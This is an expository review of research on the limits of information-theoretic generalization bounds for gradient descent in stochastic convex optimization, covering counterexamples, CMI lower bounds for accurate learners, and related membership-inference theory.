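# Limits of information-theoretic generalization bounds in stochastic convex optimization: the work of Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and co-authors

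## What are information-theoretic generalization bounds, and why test them on convex optimization?

A learning algorithm chooses a model's parameters using a finite set of training examples, and the goal is for the model to do well on new examples. Information-theoretic generalization bounds are theorems that limit how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. They are based on how strongly the algorithm's output depends on the training set. If the output would be much the same for another sample from the same source, the algorithm has had little opportunity to overfit. Mutual information measures this dependence. It is zero when two random quantities are independent and grows as one becomes more predictable from the other.

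Gintare Karolina Dziugaite has worked on such bounds for most of her career. According to the page *Gintare Karolina Dziugaite* from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, she works in Toronto as a senior research scientist for Google DeepMind and also holds an adjunct professorship at McGill University. Two papers she co-wrote set limits on the approach. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2023) proved that the standard bounds cannot explain why gradient descent succeeds on a well-understood class of convex problems. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved that on some of these problems every accurate learner must reveal much about its training sample. Mahdi Haghifam and Borja Rodríguez-Gálvez contributed equally to the first paper,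 which lists Dziugaite last of six authors. The second lists its five authors alphabetically. Haghifam and Daniel Roy, his doctoral adviser at Toronto, co-wrote both.

### The test problem

In stochastic convex optimization (SCO), a learner picks a vector w of d parameters from a convex set. The loss f(w, z) of w on an example z is convex in w for every z, so every local minimum is a global one. The examples come independently from an unknown distribution. The goal is a small expected loss F(w) on a fresh example, but the learner can compute only the average loss F̂(w) on its n training examples.

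The most important class here is convex-Lipschitz-bounded problems. In these problems, the loss changes at rate at most L, meaning |f(w, z) − f(w′, z)| ≤ L‖w − w′‖, and the parameters lie in a ball of radius R. Moving from the centre of the ball to its edge changes the loss on any example by at most LR, so LR is the natural unit of loss.

Two quantities describe how well a learner has done. The generalization gap is F minus F̂ at the learner's output, and the excess risk is F at the output minus the lowest value of F that any allowed parameters achieve. To connect them, write w* for the parameters with the lowest expected loss and ŵ for those with the lowest training loss. Averaged over training samples,

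excess risk = generalization gap + optimization error + [F̂(ŵ) − F(w*)],

where the optimization error is the distance between the output's training loss and the lowest possible training loss. The bracket is never positive on average, because ŵ fits the training data at least as well as w* does, and the training loss of the fixed vector w* averages out to F(w*). The excess risk is therefore at most the gap plus the optimization error. Ordinary convergence analysis takes care of the latter, which leaves the gap for a theory of generalization to control. (The route is sufficient without being necessary: Haghifam and colleagues point to convex problems where the excess risk of stochastic gradient descent vanishes while the gap and the optimization error do not.)

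### What gradient descent achieves, and the proof from stability

The minimax rate for this class, the best excess risk that any algorithm can guarantee across all problems in the class, is LR/√n up to a constant. A learner therefore needs on the order of (LR/ε)² examples to guarantee excess risk ε, regardless of the number of parameters d.

That absence is hard to explain by classical means. Uniform convergence, the argument that training loss and expected loss are close for all parameters at once, has an error of at least order √(d/n) here, which makes it useless once d exceeds n. Minimizing the training loss is not enough either, since some minimizers need a sample size that grows with d to generalize. The explanation therefore has to depend on the particular algorithm. Attias and colleagues give this as a reason for taking SCO as a model of modern machine learning, where gradient methods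 find good solutions in large networks even though bad solutions fit the training data equally well.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) explained why gradient descent generalizes in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, proving it through algorithmic stability, which measures how far the output can move when one training example changes. Suppose gradient descent runs with step size η from the same starting point on two training sets that differ in a single example. At any given point, the two gradients differ by at most 2L/n. In one step, the squared distance between the two paths grows by at most 4L²η² plus 4Lη/n times the current distance, because convexity ensures that the remaining term cannot increase it. Over T steps, the distance is at most 4L(η√T + ηT/n), and multiplying this by L bounds the generalization gap.

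Whether the bound is useful now depends on η and T. The textbook setting, T = n steps of size R/(L√n), makes the first term alone equal to 4LR, so the bound guarantees nothing. With T = n² steps of size R/(4Ln^(3/2)), the two stability terms are LR/√n each and the optimization error is about 2LR/√n, for a total excess risk of roughly 4LR/√n in any dimension. So many small steps are needed because the losses may have kinks, and Bassily and colleagues showed with matching lower bounds that their stability estimate is sharp up to constants. Their result is for the average of the iterates. The 2023 paper uses the final iterate, which multiplies an already negligible term by a factor of log T.

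Stochastic convex optimization is a clean test because the optimal rate is known, and a proof that doesn't use information theory shows that a widely used algorithm attains it. If an information-theoretic bound fails to give that rate for the algorithm, the bound is too loose.

### Two measures of information

The simpler measure is the input-output mutual information (IOMI), the mutual information between the whole training sample and the algorithm's output. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the joint distribution of sample and output is from the distribution they would have if they were independent. In his doctoral thesis, *Information-Theoretic Measures of Generalization in Machine Learning*, Haghifam (2023) traces bounds of this kind to overlooked work by Catoni and by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, which Russo and Zou and then Xu and Raginsky brought back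 to attention.

If the data are continuous, one example carries infinitely many digits, so an algorithm that reveals a single example can have infinite IOMI. Even reporting the mean of a Gaussian sample gives infinite IOMI. This is a defect because revealing one example out of thousands does not harm generalization, and a good measure should be small in that case.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, fixed this with a thought experiment. They draw 2n examples, arrange them in a table of n pairs, and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The other member is a "ghost" used only in the analysis. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is how much an observer who sees the table can learn about the coin flips from the algorithm's output, averaged over tables. Each pair can contribute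 at most one bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in the natural units (nats) used in the formulas, so CMI never exceeds n ln 2.

For example, with n = 3 and single numbers as data, the table could hold the pairs (1, 2), (3, 5) and (6, 10). The coins then allow eight equally likely training sets. An algorithm that ignores its data reveals nothing to the observer, so the information is zero. An algorithm that reports only whether the mean of its training set exceeds 4.5 reveals one bit, the third coin, because the mean exceeds 4.5 exactly when the set contains 10. An algorithm that reports the mean itself reveals all three coins, because the eight possible means are all different. A mean of 5, for instance, can only come from 2, 3 and 10. The mean is a simple summary, yet here it reveals the maximum information, which is 3 bits, or 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 nats.

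Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) proved in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* that CMI is never larger than IOMI. CMI is also always finite.

### The bounds for convex problems

Steinke and Zakynthinou's original bound covers losses between 0 and 1: the expected gap is at most √(2·CMI/n). Earlier IOMI bounds needed to know how the loss of a fixed w varies from example to example. Convex-Lipschitz-bounded problems promise something else, namely that the loss on a fixed example varies slowly with w. Haghifam and colleagues therefore derived new versions for this class:

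gap ≤ LR·√(2·IOMI/n)

gap ≤ LR·√(8·CMI/n)

The IOMI bound has a short proof. Because the loss has slope at most L, the gap is at most L times the average distance by which learning the value of one training example shifts the distribution of the output. This distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that turns one distribution into the other. In a ball of radius R, it is at most 2R times the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The information that the output carries about each example, summed over all n examples, is at most the IOMI, so averaging over the examples gives the formula. The proof of the CMI version is the same, with coins in place of examples. Its constant is larger, so it is tighter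 than the IOMI version only when CMI is below a quarter of IOMI.

Neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor for all learners at once, as a simple example shows. Let every example be one of two opposite unit vectors, v or −v, with equal probability, and let the loss be −L times the inner product of w and z. Every parameter then has expected loss zero, but a learner that minimizes training loss still goes to the edge of the ball in the direction of the majority of its examples, and its gap is at least LR/√(2n). Its output takes only two values, so it carries at most one bit, and both bounds equal a constant times LR/√n. (The paper gives the constant as √2 for both, but its own estimate of the information gives √8 for the CMI version. This doesn't affect the conclusion.) Better bounds are still possible for particular learners. The example also tests the bounds only where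 the information is about one bit, so it doesn't show how loose they become when the information grows with n.

The CMI bound stops being useful when the information a learner reveals about its sample grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. At the maximum, CMI = n ln 2, the n cancels and the bound equals LR·√(8 ln 2), about 2.35·LR, however many examples there are. This is weaker than the trivial bound of 2LR, which holds because the loss anywhere in the ball is within LR of the loss at its centre. If the learner reveals only a tenth of the coins, the bound falls to about 0.74·LR but still does not shrink with n. The same is true for any fixed fraction, and such bounds are usually called vacuous.

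The bound recovers the rate LR/√n only if CMI stays below a constant as n grows. With 10,000 examples, a guarantee of 4LR/√n, comparable to the one from stability, requires CMI of at most 2 nats, so the output can reveal less than three coins' worth of information out of 10,000. If the information revealed grows as √n, which would be a hundred coins' worth here, the bound still shrinks, but only at the rate n^(−1/4).

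### Earlier bounds by the same researchers

This arithmetic counts against the bounds only if good algorithms carry that much information, and Dziugaite's earlier work gave some reason to hope they don't. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used a PAC-Bayes bound, a close relative of the IOMI bound. It applies to parameters drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data, and it controls their error by the divergence between that distribution and a reference distribution fixed in advance. Starting from a trained network, they searched for a broad region of weights that worked nearly as well. On a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, they proved upper bounds of 16 to 22 percent on the test error, which was near 3 percent on held-out data. These bounds are loose, but Dziugaite and Roy knew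 of no earlier nonvacuous bound for trained networks with more parameters than training examples.

The next papers studied the training process. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, analysed a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adds Gaussian noise at every step. They bounded its information by how much the gradients from different parts of the data differ, a quantity that in their experiments was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms in earlier bounds. Their bound could still grow without limit as training went on. The 2020 paper on sharpened bounds used CMI to weight each step's contribution by a factor that usually falls towards zero. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived bounds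 for the ordinary algorithm, which has no added noise, by analysing a noisy copy that tracks it.

The most encouraging results came from classification. Haghifam, Dziugaite, Moran and Roy (2021), in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization*, showed that CMI yields the optimal error bound for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a plane. They also showed that, for any algorithm that fits its training labels perfectly, the expected error vanishes with growing n exactly when a variant of CMI, computed from the algorithm's losses, grows more slowly than n. The framework seemed able to fully characterize generalization for this kind of problem. But nobody had used it to derive the rate LR/√n for gradient descent on convex problems, which the 2023 paper attempted to do.

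## Why do the bounds fail for gradient descent?

Gradient descent can generalize well even when its output reveals almost the whole training set. Haghifam and colleagues prove this by constructing two convex-Lipschitz-bounded problems. In the first, the data are one-hot vectors, and the output of ordinary gradient descent carries so much information about them that the bounds become vacuous. In the second, the data are long strings of random bits, and adding Gaussian noise to the output, the standard remedy, does not fix the bounds.

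### The one-hot problem

Each example z is a list of d = 2n² numbers, with a 1 at a uniformly random position and zeros elsewhere. The loss is minus the inner product of the parameters w and z, so an example with its 1 at position k has loss −w(k). The parameters lie in the unit ball, which makes L = R = 1. Gradient descent starts at zero and takes n² steps of size 1/(n√n).

The gradient of the training loss is minus the average of the training examples everywhere, so every step goes in the same direction. After n² steps, the parameters equal √n times that average, scaled back to length 1 if they have left the ball. With n = 100 and d = 20,000, the output has entries of about 0.1 at the positions where training examples have their 1s and exactly zero everywhere else, so anyone who sees the output can tell which positions occurred in the training data.

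The output still generalizes. Its loss is about −0.1 on a training example and averages −0.0005 on a new one, because a new example rarely has its 1 at one of those 100 positions. The generalization gap is therefore about 0.1, or 1/√n. The excess risk is below 0.01, because no parameters in the ball have an expected loss below −0.0071.

For the CMI bound, an observer sees the table of 100 pairs and tries to work out the coin flips. If all 200 examples differ, the observer recovers every coin flip, because in each pair only the training example has its position marked in the output. The probability that they all differ is about 0.37, as in the birthday problem with 200 people and 20,000 days. CMI is then at least 0.37 × 100 × ln 2, or about 25 nats, which puts the bound above 1.4. With 10,000 examples, the true gap falls to 0.01, but the bound is still above 1.4.

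A direct count gives an even worse figure. A coin stays hidden only if the ghost, the unused member of the pair, has the same position as a training example. The chance of that is about 100 in 20,000, so on average the output reveals at least 99.5 of the 100 coins, and the bound is about 2.35, almost its maximum.

The bound becomes loose at one step of its proof. Replacing one training example removes one entry of 0.1 from the output and adds another, which moves the output by about 0.14. The proof replaces this distance with the diameter of the ball, 2, times the total variation distance, which is close to 1 here because an observer can almost always tell from the output whether a given example was used. Mutual information depends on whether an observer can tell two outputs apart, not on how far apart they are. Algorithmic stability gives the right rate because it measures the distance itself.

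### Narrower measures of information

Researchers already knew that IOMI and CMI count some information that is irrelevant to generalization, and they had proposed two fixes, but neither works on the one-hot problem.

The individual-sample bounds measure what the output reveals about each example separately. They leave out the dependence between examples that arises once the output is known. For example, if the output is the sum of two numbers, anyone who knows the output and one number can work out the other. In the CMI version, the observer sees a single pair and guesses a single coin. For one-hot data, one pair is enough, because the observer can check which of its two positions is non-zero in the output. The guess is uncertain only if the ghost shares its position with a training example. The bound is again about 2.35.

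In evaluated CMI, the observer sees only the losses on the 2n examples in the table. Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed it because a learner can inflate ordinary CMI with almost no effect on its losses, for example by storing a copy of its training set in the last decimal places of its output. But in the one-hot problem the losses also reveal the coins, because the loss is about −0.1 on a training example and exactly zero on almost every ghost.

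This measure worked well for classifiers that fit their training labels perfectly. With those classifiers, the losses can reveal which example in a pair was used for training only when the classifier mislabels the other one, so the information can be large only if the classifier makes many errors. When losses are real numbers, a difference of 0.1 identifies the training example as surely as a difference of 1, so the information can be large while the generalization gap is small. The data-dependent bounds that Dziugaite and her co-authors published in 2019 and 2020 also fail, since in this setting they are never tighter than the individual-sample bounds.

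The original proof of the individual-sample result contained an error, but correcting it did not change the theorem. The proof assumed that an observer who sees one pair also knows whether all 2n examples in the table differ, which only the full table shows. In the corrected version, Haghifam and colleagues let the observer guess the coin from the pair and the output, and show that the guess is wrong at most 45 percent of the time. They then apply Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain when a good guess exists. An error rate of 45 percent guarantees only 0.005 nats of information per coin, but that is enough to keep the bound at about 0.2 or more for every n.

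### Does adding noise help?

Gradient descent is deterministic, so even tiny differences in its output can identify the training data. Blurring the output should hide them. The Gaussian surrogate does this by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d parameters and projecting the result back into the ball. If w is the original output and w̃ the noisy one, then

gap of w ≤ gap of w̃ + E|F(w̃) − F(w)| + E|F̂(w̃) − F̂(w)|.

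An information-theoretic bound controls the gap of w̃, and the other two terms are the price of the noise: the changes it causes in the expected loss and in the training loss. Nobody has to run the noisy algorithm. It exists only in the analysis, so σ can be whatever value makes the total smallest, even if finding that value requires knowing the data distribution. (The absolute values matter. Without them the two sides differ by nothing at all, and a surrogate that ignores its data would turn the inequality into the statement that the gap equals itself.)

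In the one-hot problem, adding noise does help. Enough noise brings the information close to zero, while the training loss rises only from −0.1 to about zero and the expected loss barely changes. The total is about 0.1, which matches the true gap, and almost all of it comes from the noise's effect on the training loss. To show that the surrogate approach can fail, Haghifam and colleagues needed a problem where adding enough noise to hide the data changes the loss by much more than the true gap.

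### The bit-string problem

They adapted a loss that Amir, Koren and Livni had used in 2021 to compare gradient descent with its stochastic version. Each example z is a string of d independent fair bits, and the loss is

f(w, z) = Σ z(i)·w(i)² + λ⟨w, z⟩ + max(0, w(1), …, w(d)),

where λ is at most 1/(n√d). On the unit ball this loss is convex and changes at rate at most 4. Gradient descent takes T = 2n² steps of size η = 1/(n√(5n)), and the dimension is d = 3T·2ⁿ/4.

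The dimension is this large so that some coordinates are zero in every training example, which happens to each coordinate with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10, T is 200 and d is 153,600, so there are about 150 of these coordinates. The first two terms of the training loss do not depend on them, although each equals 1 half the time on new data.

Gradient descent marks these coordinates by lowering them one at a time. In the first step, the λ term pushes all the other coordinates slightly below zero and leaves the all-zero coordinates at zero, so they tie for the largest value. The maximum has a kink at a tie, so gradient descent can use any of several subgradients. The proof uses a rule that picks the first tied coordinate. The second step then lowers the first all-zero coordinate by η, the third step lowers the next one, and so on until every coordinate is negative and the maximum term is zero.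 For n = 10, the all-zero coordinates end at −0.014, while the others stay within 0.00013 of zero. The generalization gap is only about 0.015, because the output vector is short and the expected loss grows with the square of its length.

If the noise is small, an observer can still identify the all-zero coordinates by checking which entries exceed a threshold. The observer can then use the table to recover the coins, because the training example in each pair has zeros at all 150 of these coordinates, and a ghost would match it with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Haghifam and colleagues prove that CMI is at least n − 1.1 bits for n ≥ 16, where the maximum is n. IOMI is larger, because each all-zero coordinate reveals one bit of every training example. For n = 10, IOMI is about 1,500 bits, and the proof guarantees at least 1,199. In general, IOMI is of order n³, so the IOMI bound grows in proportion to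 n.

More noise raises the loss. The bits are fair, so the expected loss contains the term ½‖w‖², and noise of size σ in each of d directions adds about σ²d/2 to it until the output reaches the edge of the ball. Because d is exponential in n, noise that is tiny in each coordinate is large in total. For n = 10, the figures are roughly these:

| Noise per coordinate, σ | Total length of the noise, σ√d | Size of the marks, in multiples of σ | Rise in expected loss |
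|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00026 | 0.1 | 55 | 0.006 |
| 0.0026 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.014 | 5.5, before projection | 1 | 0.5 |

Noise as large as the marks would hide most of the information, but it would also raise the expected loss by about 0.5, more than thirty times the true gap, and the training loss by a similar amount. With less noise, the marks can still be detected, and the CMI bound is about 9.4. The problem gets worse as n grows, because the marks shrink like n^(−3/2), while the noise that can be added to each coordinate without raising the loss too much shrinks like 2^(−n/2).

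The published proof sets the threshold at σ = 0.1/√d, the first row of the table. Below it, the information is of order n, and above it, the loss changes by at least a constant. That constant is only about 0.0006, and the lower bound is positive only for n above 800, at which point d has about 250 digits. The small constant and the large n reflect a cautious threshold more than a weak effect. For large n, the marks are still readable when the noise has length 1, and a threshold there would give a constant near ½ for each of the two losses.

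Therefore, no noise level makes the bound shrink with n, and the surrogate analysis cannot show that gradient descent learns these problems at the optimal rate or even a slower one. Taking the better of the IOMI and CMI bounds doesn't help, because both fail on the same problem. Running gradient descent for longer doesn't help because the construction works for any number of steps of order n^α with α ≥ 2, with the step size reduced to match. These are the settings for which the stability proof gives the optimal rate.

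### PAC-Bayes bounds

The results so far concern averages over training samples. PAC-Bayes bounds, such as Dziugaite and Roy's for neural networks, hold with high probability over the sample drawn. McAllester's classical version depends on how far the output's distribution diverges from a reference distribution, the prior. A conditional version by Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou replaces the prior with the average of the output's distribution over all 2ⁿ training sets that the coins could have selected.

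Both versions fail on the bit-string problem. At every noise level, with a probability that does not fall as n grows, either the divergence is at least a constant times n or the noise changes the losses by a constant. The proof guarantees only a low probability of failure, about one in nine for the conditional version with little noise and about 2 in 100,000 with much noise. The second figure is too low to contradict a bound stated with 95 percent confidence. Both figures are low because the proof uses a crude inequality. The actual probability of failure is close to 1 for large n, because nearly every training sample produces about the same number of marks and the same rise in loss.

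The choice of prior leaves a larger gap in the argument. For the classical bound, Haghifam and colleagues use the output's distribution averaged over all training samples, which minimizes the expected divergence. They leave open whether another prior could give a tighter bound with high probability.

### How far do the results reach?

Both theorems concern the worst case over a class of problems. They show that these bounds cannot prove that gradient descent succeeds on every convex-Lipschitz-bounded problem, but the bounds may still be informative for a particular problem and distribution. The guarantee that needs explaining holds in every dimension, and so does its proof from stability, so it is a weak objection that the bit-string problem has exponential dimension and would not arise in practice.

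The result about noise needs more assumptions than the one-hot result. Its loss has a kink, and the proof covers only one rule for choosing a subgradient there. A rule that returned zero whenever zero is a valid choice would leave the all-zero coordinates where they started, so the proof's method of finding them would fail. The one-hot result needs no such rule because its loss is linear.

Haghifam and colleagues write that their results "cast some doubt" on using Gaussian surrogates to study stochastic gradient descent elsewhere, including in deep learning. They also say the results explain why the 2021 bound by Neu, Dziugaite and others, which relied on a noisy copy of the algorithm, was suboptimal. But they acknowledge that bounds from noisy final weights have been numerically nonvacuous for deep networks. These findings are compatible because the loss behaves differently in the two settings.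 In the bit-string problem, the expected loss curves upwards in all d directions, so noise raises it substantially. Around a trained network, most directions are nearly flat, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, so noise can hide much of the information about the training data while raising the loss only slightly. Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 method depended on finding such a region. The counterexample therefore gives reason to doubt that Gaussian surrogates can provide a general theory, but it doesn't undermine a bound computed for a given network.

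One of the paper's open questions is how many dimensions the failure requires. Its constructions use about n² for ordinary gradient descent and about n²·2ⁿ for the noisy version. The count of hidden coins above shows that far fewer are enough for ordinary gradient descent. With d = 10n, a ghost shares its position with a training example only about one time in ten, so the output still reveals some 90 percent of the coins. The exponential dimension in the noisy case is harder to reduce, because it is the reason that even small noise loosens the bound substantially.

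The one-hot problem shows that the analysis without noise can fail even when the loss is smooth. It does not settle whether Gaussian surrogates also fail when the loss is smooth or strongly convex.

The authors also ask whether another surrogate could succeed, either a single recipe for all problems or one tailored to each problem's loss and data distribution. For a single recipe, they suggest starting with the Gibbs algorithm, which draws parameters at random, favouring those with low training loss. Peng and colleagues have since recovered the rate LR/√n for gradient descent with surrogates that depend on the training data itself.

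## How much must any accurate learner reveal about its training data?

Livni (2023) proved in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* that every accurate learner, not only gradient descent, has IOMI that grows at least in proportion to the dimension d, up to logarithmic factors, on some data distribution. If a learner reaches excess risk ε from n examples, some distribution makes its IOMI at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. At the optimal rate, where ε is about 1/√n, this lower bound is d/n^(7/2). (Livni's discussion gives d/n^(5/2), which doesn't match his theorem but leads to the same conclusion.) For any fixed n, the IOMI generalization bound therefore becomes vacuous once d is large enough.

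The loss in Livni's construction is simple: the squared distance between w and z. It is smooth, and it is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Uniform convergence gives a generalization bound of order 1/√n for this loss in any dimension, so the IOMI bound fails on a problem where a classical method works.

Each example in this theorem's construction is a list of d signs, so a learner that stored just one example would already have an IOMI of about d, which exceeds the theorem's lower bound. The theorem therefore does not show that accurate learners must memorize much of their data. CMI removes this ambiguity because it counts at most one bit per example.

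Livni asked how large the CMI of an accurate learner must be. Attias and colleagues answered in a 2024 paper that won a best paper award at ICML. With L = R = 1, they construct a convex-Lipschitz-bounded problem on which every ε-learner has CMI of order at least 1/ε² for some data distribution. For strongly convex losses, the lower bound is of order 1/ε. Both lower bounds match the optimal sample complexity of their class, up to logarithmic factors. The theorems require ε to be below a fixed constant and d to be large compared with n. They also cover learners whose output may leave the ball.

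A learner can keep its CMI near this minimum by ignoring surplus data. To achieve excess risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it can take one pass of gradient steps over the first m = (128/ε²)·log(2/δ) examples and output the average of its iterates. Its CMI is then at most m bits, because the other examples don't affect the output. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, m is about 68,000, so a learner with ten million examples can ignore more than 99 percent of them. A learner must reveal a constant fraction of its sample only when the sample is no larger than it needs.

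### An example of the leak

Suppose the training set is n = 100 random vectors with a million entries each, and each entry is 0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability. Each vector has length 1, and any two are nearly orthogonal, with an inner product of about 0.001 in absolute value. Their average has length about 0.1, so multiplying it by 10 gives an output of length about 1. The output's inner product with any training vector is about 0.1, because that vector contributes 10 × 1/100 of itself to the output. With a fresh vector, the inner product is only about 0.001 in absolute value. Anyone who has the output and a candidate vector can therefore tell whether the vector was in the training set.

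The leak in this example is not necessary for accuracy. The true mean of the vectors is zero, so if the loss is minus the inner product of w and z, every w has expected loss zero. A learner that always output the zero vector would be perfectly accurate and reveal nothing about its training data. For accuracy to require a leak, the mean must differ slightly from zero in a direction that the learner has to find.

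The hard distribution must also depend on the learner. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, show this with a hybrid learner built around any one publicly known distribution. The hybrid first checks whether the sample average is close to the known mean. If it is, the hybrid outputs the best parameters for that distribution, which were fixed in advance. Otherwise it runs an ordinary accurate learner. With n of order log(1/δ)/ε², the hybrid is accurate on every distribution, up to a constant factor in ε. On the known distribution, its output almost always reveals only that the check succeeded. The lower bound therefore guarantees that each learner has a bad distribution, but it cannot guarantee a single distribution that is bad for all learners.

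### Why accuracy forces correlation

Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, explain the mechanism for an algorithm that estimates a mean. Let μ be the true mean, x̄ the average of the training examples and a the algorithm's output. Score each example x by the inner product of a − μ and x − μ. Averaged over the training set, the score is

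⟨a − x̄, x̄ − μ⟩ + ‖x̄ − μ‖².

The sampling error x̄ − μ remains random even when the data are known, because μ is unknown. No rule for choosing *a* can reliably make it point against this error, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is always positive, so the average score is positive for training examples and zero for fresh ones.

Attias and colleagues use the loss −⟨w, z⟩ on the unit ball, where each example z has d entries equal to ±1/√d. If the examples have mean μ, the expected loss of w is −⟨w, μ⟩ and its minimum is −‖μ‖, so an output within ε of the minimum satisfies ⟨w, μ⟩ ≥ ‖μ‖ − ε. They draw each coordinate of μ uniformly between −12ε/√d and 12ε/√d, which makes ‖μ‖ at least 4ε on average. If the learner misses accuracy ε with probability at most δ, then ⟨w, μ⟩ is at least 3ε − 2δ on average.

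A fingerprinting lemma turns this correlation with the unknown mean into correlation with the examples. Consider one coordinate, rescaled so that each example contributes a sign xᵢ = ±1 with mean p, where p is uniform between −a and a. For any output w computed from the signs,

E[ (a² − p²)/(1 − p²) · w · Σ(xᵢ − p) ] = 2·E[p·w].

To see why, let g(p) be the average output when the mean is p. The mean affects the output only through the examples, so differentiating their probabilities gives g′(p) = E[w·Σ(xᵢ − p)]/(1 − p²). Multiplying by a² − p², which is zero at both ends of the range, and integrating by parts over p gives the right-hand side. So an output that tends to rise with p must correlate with the signs it was computed from.

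The rest of the proof counts how many examples must share this correlation:

1. Summing the lemma over all coordinates, with a = 12ε, gives each training example a score Tᵢ = ⟨Aw, zᵢ − μ⟩. The matrix A multiplies each coordinate by a weight between 0 and 144ε². The scores add up to at least 6ε − 4δ on average, which is at least 2ε when δ ≤ ε.
2. The vector Aw has length at most 144ε², and the centred examples are nearly orthogonal, so Aw cannot align strongly with many of them. With high probability, the squares of the scores add up to at most K·(144ε²)², where K is a constant.
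3. Examples with scores below ε/n contribute at most ε in total, which leaves at least ε for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, there must be at least ε²/(K·(144ε²)²) = 1/(20,736·K·ε²) of them.
4. The score of a ghost is random with mean zero and typical size at most 144ε²/√d. If d is large enough, all n ghosts score below ε/n with high probability. The observer can then recover the coin for every pair in which one member exceeds this threshold.

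In the strongly convex case, the loss has an added term ½‖w‖², so the excess risk is half the squared distance from w to μ. The correlations between w − μ and the centred examples then sum to at least about 1/3, while their squares sum to order ε. The same counting argument gives 1/ε examples.

The constant in the convex result is very small. K is at least about 1, so at ε = 0.001 the proof's lower bound is fewer than 50 revealed examples. On the same distributions, the rescaled average needs about 57,000 examples to reach this accuracy, and in high dimension it reveals nearly all of them. The proof gives the correct dependence on ε, but its bound is far below the number of examples a natural learner reveals.

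The published version of the paper by Attias and colleagues requires a dimension d of order n⁴ log n. The revised arXiv version requires only n² log n, after Sasha Voitovych suggested a sharper inequality for the sum of squares. The revised proof supports a still smaller dimension for learners that use no more data than they need. Its condition on the ghosts is d of order ε²n² log n, which becomes n log n when n is about 1/ε². The authors simplify this condition to n² log n by replacing ε with 1.

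### Can an attacker identify individual examples?

A learner can have a large CMI without letting anyone identify a particular training example, because its output could reveal little about any single coin but much about all of them together. To rule this out, Attias and colleagues define a recall game, which formalizes tracing. In round i of n, an adversary sees the learner's output, the data distribution and one example. A fair coin decides whether that example is the i-th training example or a fresh draw, and the adversary must say which.

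The adversary must be both sound and able to recall training examples. It is ξ-sound if the probability that it accuses at least one of the n fresh examples is at most ξ, which rules out the trivial strategy of accusing everything. It recalls m examples if, with at least some constant probability, it correctly identifies at least m members of the training set.

The adversary in the proof computes the score T for the example it sees and declares it a training example if T is at least ε/n. For any fixed ξ, this test is ξ-sound when the dimension is high enough. If the learner uses the standard sample size, of order log(1/δ)/ε², the adversary recalls on the order of 1/ε² training examples for some data distribution. In the strongly convex case, it recalls on the order of 1/ε, and this also holds for any larger sample.

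The convex theorem is weaker than its summary suggests. The published version requires recall with probability at least 1/3, but the revised version allows logarithmic factors, and its proof gives a probability of only about 1/log(1/δ). The proof bounds the average number of identified examples, which is of order 1/ε², while the sample is larger by a factor of log(1/δ). The proof therefore cannot rule out a learner that occasionally exposes most of its sample but usually exposes little of it.

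Levi and Dagan try to extend tracing to reconstruction, where the attacker outputs training examples without first receiving candidates. Their adversary designs a distribution with a searchable structure, derives candidates from the learner's output and applies the tracing test to each. They state that this recovers a constant fraction of the sample from any ε-learner, but their theorem assumes n ≤ 1/(13,824·ε²). No ε-learner can work with so few examples, so the theorem needs better constants before it applies to any learner. The expected sum of the scores in the fingerprinting argument must be at least 2ε and cannot exceed 144ε²√n, so n must be at least 1/(5,184·ε²).

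### What must the attacker know?

The score depends on the true mean μ, which a real attacker would have to estimate. The published version includes a remark that a constant number of fresh samples could replace knowledge of the distribution, but the revised version omits it.

Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, show that the answer depends on what the attacker knows about the data distribution. They study algorithms that estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution and add noise of size ρ relative to the spread of the data. An attacker who does not know the covariance, which describes how the coordinates vary together, can need on the order of n + n²ρ² reference samples to infer whether an example was in the training data. When ρ is a constant, this is on the order of n², far more than the n training examples, and a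 higher dimension does not reduce it. Known attacks use only about n reference samples, so audits based on them may underestimate the risk.

An attacker who knows the covariance needs far fewer reference samples. About min(n, 1/ρ²) are enough once d is of order n + n²ρ², and in higher dimensions a single sample can suffice. This case is closer to the problem of Attias and colleagues, whose coordinates are independent and have nearly equal variances. Their remark about a constant number of samples is therefore plausible for their construction, where d is at least of order n², but it does not carry over to data with unknown correlations.

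### Consequences for generalization bounds and compression

The CMI bound is vacuous for every learner that uses the optimal number of examples, because on the hard distribution the learner's CMI is of the same order as n. The 2023 paper had shown this only for gradient descent.

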